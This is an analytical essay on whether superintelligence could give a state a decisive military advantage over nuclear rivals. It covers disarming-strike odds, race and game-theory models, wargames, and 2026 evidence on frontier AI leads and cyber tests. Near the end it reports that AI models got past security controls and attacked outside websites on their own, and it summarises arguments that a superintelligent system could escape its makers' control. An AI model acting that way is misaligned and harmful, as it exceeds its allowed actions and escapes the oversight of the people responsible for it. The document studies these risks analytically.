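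Such a period would be easier to hide if the breakthrough were in software. The attacker might suddenly become much better at analysing the images and signals it already collects, and nobody outside would notice. A network of ocean sensors or thousands of interceptors would be visible for years before it was finished. If the decisive improvement required both software and new hardware, the rival would see the hardware being built and be warned.

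Pimpale considers whether the leader should hide its preparations or reveal them, the same dilemma that Green and Long found with clandestine capabilities. Espionage might expose a hidden plan, and even a plan that stayed secret would gain nothing unless the leader fought a nuclear war. If the leader revealed its superiority, the rival might give in without a war. The same military systems could therefore support either a single decisive act or a held threat. In both cases, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario, they would come from years of continuous AI use.

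How long a nuclear-armed rival can hold out may depend on its own AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to improve its defences. According to the essay, the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry. The essay also argues that Russia will probably fall behind unless a country such as China helps it, and that small nuclear powers are much more vulnerable to a disarming strike.

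### The chance of destroying 200 targets

Suppose that a rival has 200 separate targets, such as silos, launchers and submarines, and that the attacker destroys each one with probability p. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

p²⁰⁰.

For three values of p, the table shows this chance, the average number of survivors, and what happens if the rival doubles its number of targets.

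| Success on each target | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average number of survivors out of 200 | Chance of destroying all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 2 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 | 96% |

A 99 percent success rate against each target, though excellent for most military tasks, would fail to disarm the rival about seven times in eight. If failure would be ten times as bad as success would be good, the attacker needs a 10 in 11 chance of disarming the rival, which requires a success rate of about 99.95 percent per target. Doubling the number of targets, perhaps with convincing decoys that the attacker also has to destroy, greatly reduces the chance of disarming the rival at 99 percent but barely changes it at 99.99 percent. If AI could achieve 99.99 percent, building more launchers would not be enough to protect the rival.

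The results probably wouldn't be independent, however, which could help or hurt the attacker. Suppose the whole attack relies on one stolen code that has a 99 percent chance of being genuine. If the code is genuine, the attacker finds and destroys all 200 targets; otherwise, they all survive. Each target still has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying them all rises from 13 percent to 99 percent. The average number of survivors is still two, because the rare failure leaves all 200.

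Now suppose the attacker is always two weapons short, and nobody can predict which two targets it will miss. Each target again has a 99 percent chance of destruction, but the chance of destroying all of them is zero. A success rate per target is therefore little help, by itself, in estimating the chance of destroying them all.

The most troubling failures for an attacker are those in which one cause defeats many parts of the plan, because the attacker may not know the cause exists. A new type of decoy might fool every sensor, or an early explosion might alert all the remaining launchers. The attacker can compensate for ordinary equipment failures by aiming several weapons at each target, but extra weapons don't help if it has the wrong location. If there is a 5 percent chance that the plan rests on a mistake, even flawless execution can't raise the chance of success above 95 percent. Fearon's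 point about testing applies here, since practicing the parts separately is unlikely to expose a mistake that affects all of them.

### Crises as auctions in risk

Some leaders might accept a strike that left their rival a few weapons. Winter-Levy describes an old dispute among nuclear strategists over whether such a strike would be worthwhile. Many academics hold that destroying 90 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would be of little use, since the remainder could still devastate the United States. China has about 600 warheads, so about 60 would remain. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Supporters also think that being able to limit damage makes American threats more believable.

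Fearon explains why partial success may not give a state much power over a rival. A conflict between states without nuclear weapons is like a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with the weaker army can still raise the bid and may win if it cares more about the issue.

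A simple calculation shows what AI would have to change. Suppose a state would gain V by winning a dispute and lose C in a nuclear war. It accepts a risk r only if

r × C < V.

Suppose a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of damage to each side. Winning the dispute is worth 10 to the stronger state, so it would accept up to a 1 percent risk of war. The weaker state's government would lose power, which it values at 500, if it lost the dispute, so it would accept up to a 50 percent risk. If AI halved the damage the stronger state expects to suffer, that state would accept up to a 2 percent risk. For it to accept as much risk as the weaker state, AI would have to cut the expected damage by 98 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that limiting damage matters most when both sides care about the dispute roughly equally.

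Fearon uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons can do for a weak state. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, about a fourteenth of the United States' and a fiftieth of China's, and its economy is tiny in comparison. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Now North Korea's arsenal makes an invasion very dangerous, and the United States has been unable to force it to give up its weapons. Winter-Levy puts the combined American and South Korean economies at about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, ten times the gap that Sytsma treated as extreme.

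The comparison with North Korea shows that a state can become far richer than a nuclear-armed rival without being able to dictate to it. But North Korea can also deter an attack with conventional missiles that can reach Seoul, and the comparison concerns ordinary wealth, not a superintelligence that might find its launchers.

### What is left if disarming fails

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a single decisive act against one of them would not have to meet the conditions above unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to defend it. Fearon expects AGI to make weapons more effective against countries without nuclear weapons and in disputes over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He compares this to the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Once several states have the technology, he doesn't expect it to help attackers more than defenders, because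 better targeting is especially dangerous for troops crossing open ground.

Cyberattacks could help a state in a conventional war, particularly if only one side had AGI. If both had it, neither could be sure its own systems would work, which Fearon thinks might make both sides slightly less willing to start a complicated operation.

A leader could still seek gains against a nuclear power that are too small to justify nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a series of limited demands, supported by propaganda, conventional military superiority and untraceable attacks on industry. The Modern War Institute recommends returning to Cold War work on the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that fear of nuclear war can make smaller conflicts seem safer to start. But nobody knows exactly which demands a rival would risk nuclear war to resist. Winter-Levy adds that states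 have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents with sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns.

The leader could also outgrow its rival. The same essay describes a scenario in which Russia keeps its warheads while its economy and other sources of influence decline, and compares this to the economic strain that contributed to the Soviet collapse. A disarming strike would then be unnecessary, but the process could take many years, and a government facing collapse might become more willing to take nuclear risks. Fearon thinks AGI's most important military effect may be to make one country's defence industry far more efficient than anyone else's.

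## Race models and strategy exercises

Even if AI can never disarm a nuclear-armed state, a government that expects a rival's AI project to leave it defenceless in five years might attack now, while it can still fight on equal terms. The rival could promise to treat it well, but nobody could enforce that promise once the rival was dominant. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and it can lead to war even when both governments would prefer a peaceful bargain.

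### Fighting before the balance shifts

Some invented numbers show how little certainty such an attack might need. Two states each hold half of something worth 100. A war now would give each an even chance of taking everything and would cost each of them 10, so fighting is worth 40 and peace is worth 50. Then one state discovers the other's superintelligence project. It thinks the project will succeed with probability b and leave it with nothing, and that a war would stop the project. Peace is now worth 50(1 − b), so attacking is better if

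40 > 50(1 − b),

which is true whenever b is above 20 percent. A guarantee of 40 after the breakthrough would be enough to prevent the war, but by then the rival would be strong enough to take the 40 back.

The state's decision to attack depends only on its estimate of b, not on whether the project is actually about to succeed or fail. Nuclear weapons make the attack less tempting. If war reduces each side's payoff by 40 instead of 10, fighting is worth only 10, and the state attacks only if it is more than 80 percent sure of losing everything.

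In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate. A state that already had AGI might also attack to keep its advantage, much as some Americans proposed to do with the atomic bomb in the 1940s.

Mueller suggests, however, that China's leaders might let the United States reach AGI first because they expect China to be better at putting it to use. They would then want to steal American research, which an attack could destroy. A government that believes the gains come from continuous use has much less reason to start a preventive war.

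Mueller also considers how a promise might become more believable. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, and when neither side has much to gain by breaking the agreement. Trade between two roughly equal powers can meet these conditions, but the conditions are much harder to meet after one side has won decisively, because the loser may have nothing left to withhold.

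### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a choice of speed. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Neither knows what the other has chosen, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff, A, which includes the benefits of spreading the technology through its economy. The other receives a payoff, B, from adopting it later.

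If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for catastrophes such as losing control of the system or a war between great powers.

Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whatever its rival does. It adds the cost c only if the rival is holding back, since an accelerating rival has already imposed that cost on both. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

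(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Each country then does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger than the left-hand side, the race is a coordination game, in which each country prefers to do whatever its rival does.

Suppose A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.2 and c = 10. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is more than 10, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what one country can expect.

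| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 26 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 50 |

Both countries accelerate and receive 50, though they could have had 60.

B depends largely on how AGI pays off. If the winner can settle the contest with a single decisive act, the loser gets almost nothing. If the gains come from years of use and the loser can copy the technology, B may be close to A. The formula also implies that holding back is a country's best choice only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. The results below use the same A and x as before.

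| Payoff for coming second (B) | Gain from accelerating | Confidence needed if c = 10 | Confidence needed if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | no level is enough | 75% |
| 20 | 24 | no level is enough | 60% |
| 50 | 15 | no level is enough | 38% |
| 80 | 6 | 60% | 15% |

A country that expects to do well from second place can hold back even if it distrusts its rival. If it expects to lose everything by coming second, it must fear catastrophe much more before it can hold back. When the catastrophe seems mild, it can hold back only if the rules or payoffs of the race change.

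Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same benefits and risks, but they acknowledge that different perceptions would change the game. Suppose we change the example so that China thinks coming second is worth 20, the United States thinks it is worth 80, and c is 10. China will accelerate whatever the United States does. The United States would prefer that both hold back, but it expects 74 if it holds back alone and 80 if it accelerates too, so it accelerates. One government's belief in a decisive prize is enough to make both accelerate, even if that belief is wrong.

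### Repeated choices and sabotage

In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI may arrive before the next. They might agree to hold back, each warning that it will accelerate permanently if it catches the other cheating. With the values in the first table, a country that cheats expects 74 if AGI arrives before its rival reacts and 50 if it arrives later, compared with 60 if it keeps the agreement. If AI already in use earns the same in every case, cheating is the better choice only when AGI has more than about a 42 percent chance of arriving in that round.

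A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating, so good monitoring shortens the rounds and can make restraint work even when the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if played once. The model also includes the income countries earn from existing AI during the race. If two cautious countries would earn more than two hasty ones, they have another reason to wait. This income matters most to governments that think AGI is far away.

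*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. They would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but in the basic game both choose sabotage. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, the threat of sabotage is supposed to be enough.

Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Abraham and colleagues found a more hopeful result for repeated play. Repetition usually restrains players because they expect to be punished later for cheating, but a country that expects to win a wonder weapon may expect to escape punishment. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's games only when they include risks that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse, the spread of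 dangerous systems, or AI with the wrong goals.

Both sets of games depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. They are useful for tracing what a government would do if it held a certain belief, but not for deciding whether it should hold that belief.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some American writers and officials want a government project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their own survival first.

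If that is true, they argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, because it could take away their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The two countries might launch a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories rather than wait. They would know the United States could respond with nuclear weapons, but might judge that it would not do so over a limited strike.

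The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know how far the project had come, or thought they could still win. Rivals that didn't understand would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. Secrecy is unlikely to work for a project that needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. Rivals that expect to win might not attack, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. The American lead would also disappear if spies could steal the research, while preventing such theft would give rivals more reason to attack.

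A project that survived all this could still lose control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely that is, but they argue that a system able to defeat the armed forces of great powers would be a deadly threat to its makers if it escaped their control. To be decisive, it would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Even a system that obeyed its operators would give a few people overwhelming power at home, which they could use to end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

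How far this changes the decision depends on the size of the risks. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about survival would race. It would hold back if it could get the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. It would also hold back if racing carried, say, a separate 15 percent risk of a ruinous war, because the combined risk of racing would then be about 23.5 percent.

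Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for the coordination game described above. Each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do so, and because a race would be so dangerous, verification would not have to be perfect. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that states race out of fear. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake would still be tempted to race even if its rival had stopped. In the RAND model, this temptation is the prize A − B, and believing that superintelligence is decisive increases both the prize and the danger. The argument shows convincingly that racing would be dangerous if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't fully establish that trust would be enough to stop a race.

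### If the advantage comes only from use

Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to a sudden leap in capability. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, they expect other states to keep rough military parity by developing and adopting it themselves. A rival would then have little reason to bomb a data centre, because its security would not depend on who had the newest model. Developers would also have more time to learn to control each generation of systems before building the next. Gradual progress would therefore remove the urgent reason to race and most of the trap.

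They also discuss a leader that slowly pulls away until it is dominant. They consider this less likely than a sudden leap because the gains would spread across borders and because the losing states would see the result coming and could respond with force or espionage long before the end. This second reason may justify doubting that the leader would succeed, but it gives little reason to expect peace.

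Forethought's scenario of one country outgrowing the world is a slow advance of this kind, and the leader's rivals might calculate that they will be powerless in ten years. If they believe this, they face the full commitment problem again. They may have longer to negotiate than they would before a sudden breakthrough, but they also have longer to attack, and they might be wrong about the trend. In Sytsma's simulation, leads without an intelligence explosion seldom became overwhelming within 20 years, so a state that fought to prevent an overwhelming lead would often have fought unnecessarily.

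A treaty would also be harder to write if the advantage came from continuous use. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is not built into the whole economy. A single giant superintelligence project might meet both conditions, but AI that runs factories, hospitals and supply depots meets neither, and inspecting it would expose commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI in general is in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards that would make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware.

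If a decisive superintelligent capability were valuable only when used continuously, states would probably have less reason to race for it and fewer ways to stop if they raced anyway.

### Exercises with officials and experts

Models leave out how people argue when they have incomplete information and two hours to decide. RAND has tried to observe this in its Day After AGI exercises. RAND says the participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the group recommends a response to a crisis.

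Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, they learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI and had asked for direct government support.

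Participants who believed that AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could speed up American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. These two worries correspond closely to the prize and the cost in the RAND model.

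The groups treated the value of being first as an open question. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage and what long-term benefits using it might bring. They also had to judge whether the technical claims were true. How much time they thought they had depended on how they defined AGI, so people could hear the same announcement and disagree about whether there was an emergency.

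Girven, who works on the series, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play by policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report on a scenario about an AI-generated virus, lists 119 participants in ten runs, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists. If the Two Moonshots groups were about as large, they had roughly 70 to 80 participants in total.

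In another game, Intelligence Rising, at least four teams play governments such as China's or technology companies such as Google, in conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman cite it as evidence for their argument, because teams that have fallen behind regularly end up in direct military conflict. But the same beliefs evidently don't always lead to war, since players also often reach international agreements. Those agreements then come under strain, and unexpected crises can change the course of a game.

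These results are weak evidence about what governments would do. Players don't face the real consequences of a wrong decision, and the people playing Chinese leaders, if anyone plays them, are usually not Chinese leaders themselves. The designers also choose which dangers to emphasize. Intelligence Rising is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its players might have such risks in mind from the start. In Two Moonshots, the news of a $200 billion Chinese programme already suggests a race.

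It is also unclear why participants differed. Believing in a first-mover advantage may have made some of them more aggressive, or people who already distrusted China may have been drawn to both the belief and the aggressive response. To separate these explanations, the organisers could randomly assign groups to different briefings, telling some that AGI would bring a lasting lead and others that rivals would catch up within a year. They would need many groups because people in the same discussion influence each other, which makes six runs closer to six observations than to 75.

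Girven says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". By that standard, the demand for a quick way to test claims about AGI is a useful result, because a government could develop one without knowing which scenario, if any, will occur.

### Surviving a rival's breakthrough

Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it approaches or what it can do. He doesn't think fear alone will cause a war. Leaders must also conclude that attacking is better than waiting, and they usually avoid risks they know are large. He is more worried about small attacks, such as secret sabotage, which may look easy and safe but then escalate.

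Contributors to the volume disagree about whether faster progress would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when governments can't tell what their rivals have, so a quicker and more open race might reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Knowing more about their rivals would calm governments only if what they learned were reassuring. In the example at the start of this section, a state that learned for certain that its rival was about to succeed would have more reason to attack.

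Mueller advises a leading state whose rival already feels insecure not to exaggerate the military power AGI will bring. He admits that the American government has little control over such exaggeration, because companies and individuals have strong reasons to make dramatic claims that attract investment. Chinese officials can also read those claims. Katzke and Futerman point to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which calls for democracies to use AI to gain military superiority and imagines an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

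Since governments can't easily control what others believe, they might try to make the belief less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's breakthrough by making its own AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep options open whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

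In the first example, the threatened state expected to be left with nothing, so it would attack if it thought its rival had more than a 20 percent chance of success. If it could count on keeping 30 after the breakthrough, it would attack only if it put that chance above 50 percent. Similarly, in the race model, a country gains 24 by accelerating when the payoff for coming second is 20, but only 9 when that payoff is 70, which is less than the cost of 10. The race is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, although each country still needs to be 90 percent confident that the other will hold back.

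A state can ride out a rival's breakthrough only if it still has the means to do so afterwards. Backup data centres would not help much against a rival that could find every missile submarine. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes make the strategy look more promising, but Pimpale expects that a leader in AI could outpace each countermeasure, which makes it look less so. A rival might also see the preparations as a step towards dominance. Mueller thinks this is manageable because most measures that protect AI infrastructure add little offensive power.

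Private companies own most of the American infrastructure, and Mueller expects them to resist paying for spare capacity and stronger security unless they are convinced of the need. The government would have to persuade them that a foreign state might attack over AGI, without making AGI sound so decisive that an attack became more likely.

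## How AI capabilities have been withheld, used and matched since 2025

The players in those exercises had to guess how long a lead in AI would last and what its owner would do with it. AI companies now provide some evidence on both, because they keep overtaking one another and several have built models they consider too dangerous to give to everyone. But these companies are not states, and none of their models is a superintelligence.

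### How long first place lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch measures a lead as the number of days between the release of a top-scoring model and the release of the next model to beat it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led for 352 days. By June 2026, 17 other models had taken the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

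Companies hold the lead for longer than their individual models do. o1 took first place from o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days in a row. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version that scored only half a point higher. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, but acknowledges that some increases are too small to be statistically significant. In its June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are practically tied, at 161.3 and 161.0.

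Governments would care more about one country's lead over another. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. A leading American model is therefore likely to be overtaken within weeks by another American model.

### How fast others catch up

A state without its own advanced laboratory can wait for an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone can download and run it privately. Several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies.

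Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, because Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's actual score had to be higher, the lag would be six months.

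The average difference in score was 8 points. The top score rose by about 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that rate, 8 points is about six months of progress, which agrees with the stricter test.

The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include a model that nobody outside the company has tested. This is a serious limitation, since a state with a decisive capability might well keep it secret.

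The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separately measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones (those whose weights are private) in cyber ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for technically minded novices and others for experts with at least ten years' experience. It then found the earlier closed model that performed about as well and compared release dates. It also ran longer tests on simulated networks. Across both kinds of test, the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

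A later estimate by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's separate index of cyber ability.

| Comparison | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | Epoch AI's general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind the best of any kind | Epoch AI's general index, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
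| Open-weight models behind closed ones | AISI's short cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Best open-weight model tested behind closed ones | AISI's simulated network, mid-2026 | almost 7 months |
| Best open-weight model behind closed ones | Epoch AI's cyber index, late 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

If a lead had the same chance of ending each month and lasted seven months on average, it would survive a full year only about one time in six. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, persistence that low favours using a single-use capability at once. A rival that catches up doesn't necessarily ruin the leader's capability, but in cyber conflict it can use an equally good AI model to search its own networks for flaws.

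### Tests on simulated networks

One of AISI's simulated company networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen since testing began.

By July a model that was about to become open-weight could also complete the network, though rarely. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

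The lead therefore lasted about three months if it ended when an open-weight model first succeeded, but longer if an open-weight model also had to match the leading model's reliability. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can try many weakly defended companies, but even seven in ten would be far too low for a single decisive act against a nuclear-armed rival.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra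 succeeded in all 12 runs, at a typical cost of $168.

AI models can go from failing a test completely to passing it completely from one generation to the next, surprising even the people who designed the test. This gives some support to strategists who expect decisive capabilities to appear suddenly. A rival government with less access would find such a jump even harder to foresee, which would weaken any deterrence that depends on warning signs.

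But the test was easier than attacking a real, well-defended organisation. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no human security team was watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, one important security feature was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI still considers the results a minimum, because more computing power or human guidance might improve them. Peter Haigh, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

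Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. That would be roughly four to 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Most of the measured lags fall within that range, which also allows for a much longer lag.

### Who gets access

Companies have responded to these abilities by restricting who can use them. In November 2026, Anthropic was still keeping Mythos Preview out of general release and offering it to selected organisations for defensive work, according to the journalists Luz Ding and Mark Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

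In June a directive from Donald Trump barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had just released, and the company took both offline. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that two weeks later the American government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but objected to making this the long-term default.

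OpenAI also runs an access programme, Daybreak. In August it divided Daybreak into two tiers and gave the higher one a more advanced cybersecurity model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In September it released GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on the public version. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, and rated it "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. At first, only selected customers in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, could use it.

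CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI intended to expand access to GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks. It opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to all of them on the day it introduced the new one. OpenAI seems to be delaying wider access rather than reserving the model for a future crisis.

Astra shows that a company can sell a model for everyday work while withholding some of the model's capabilities. A government that did the same with a superintelligence would need restrictions that withstand theft and users' attempts to get around them.

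### What the selected users do

Most of the documented work is repeatedly finding and repairing software flaws. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme, were already using Mythos Preview for this when Anthropic announced it in April. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this was more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The timing suggests that AI caused much of the increase, but doesn't show how much came from Mythos Preview.

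OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core, or kernel, of the Linux operating system, 588 of them new. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed repairs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the early users and says independent verification is limited. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw.

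This is continuous use with restricted access. An owner preparing a single attack would have kept the most useful flaws secret, but OpenAI reported them so that others could repair them. The benefit doesn't depend on frightening anyone, and it lasts even after rivals build an equally good model, because repaired flaws stay repaired. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, and even a few months can help if they use them.

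Companies have good reasons to behave this way that may not apply to states. An attack would be a crime, and the targets would be their own customers. An intelligence agency with the same model might report most of the flaws it found and keep a few for its own operations. The flaws it kept would not appear in any public record, so the disclosures are better evidence about companies than about governments.

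Attackers also use AI continuously, and they don't need the leading models. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Many targets are evidently weak enough to attack with an older model.

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI got past security controls and attacked outside websites, though neither company had chosen to attack. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 0.07 percent of graded test runs that had no additional safety instructions, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. At the lower rate, a million similar runs would still produce about 700 violations. A government that kept such a system as a threat would need to prevent it from attacking on its own, particularly in a crisis, when a rival might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

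### Restrictions and deterrence

Governments have treated these models as dangerous and valuable, but the documented measures are restrictions rather than threats. The American directive in June kept Anthropic's models from foreign users. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had told Washington that "he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". O'Brien reports that Sacks said this in a dispute over who was to blame for the extra scrutiny, and Sacks did not threaten another country with American use of the model.

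In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as "strategic assets". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a global agreement in response to the latest advances, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

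None of these measures includes a warning to a rival about what it must not do and what would happen if it did. They also can't show which payoff a government expects, since it would restrict exports whether it was planning a strike, preparing a threat, protecting its industry or worried about criminals. Governments can threaten each other privately, so one could have used a model as a deterrent without it appearing in the public record.

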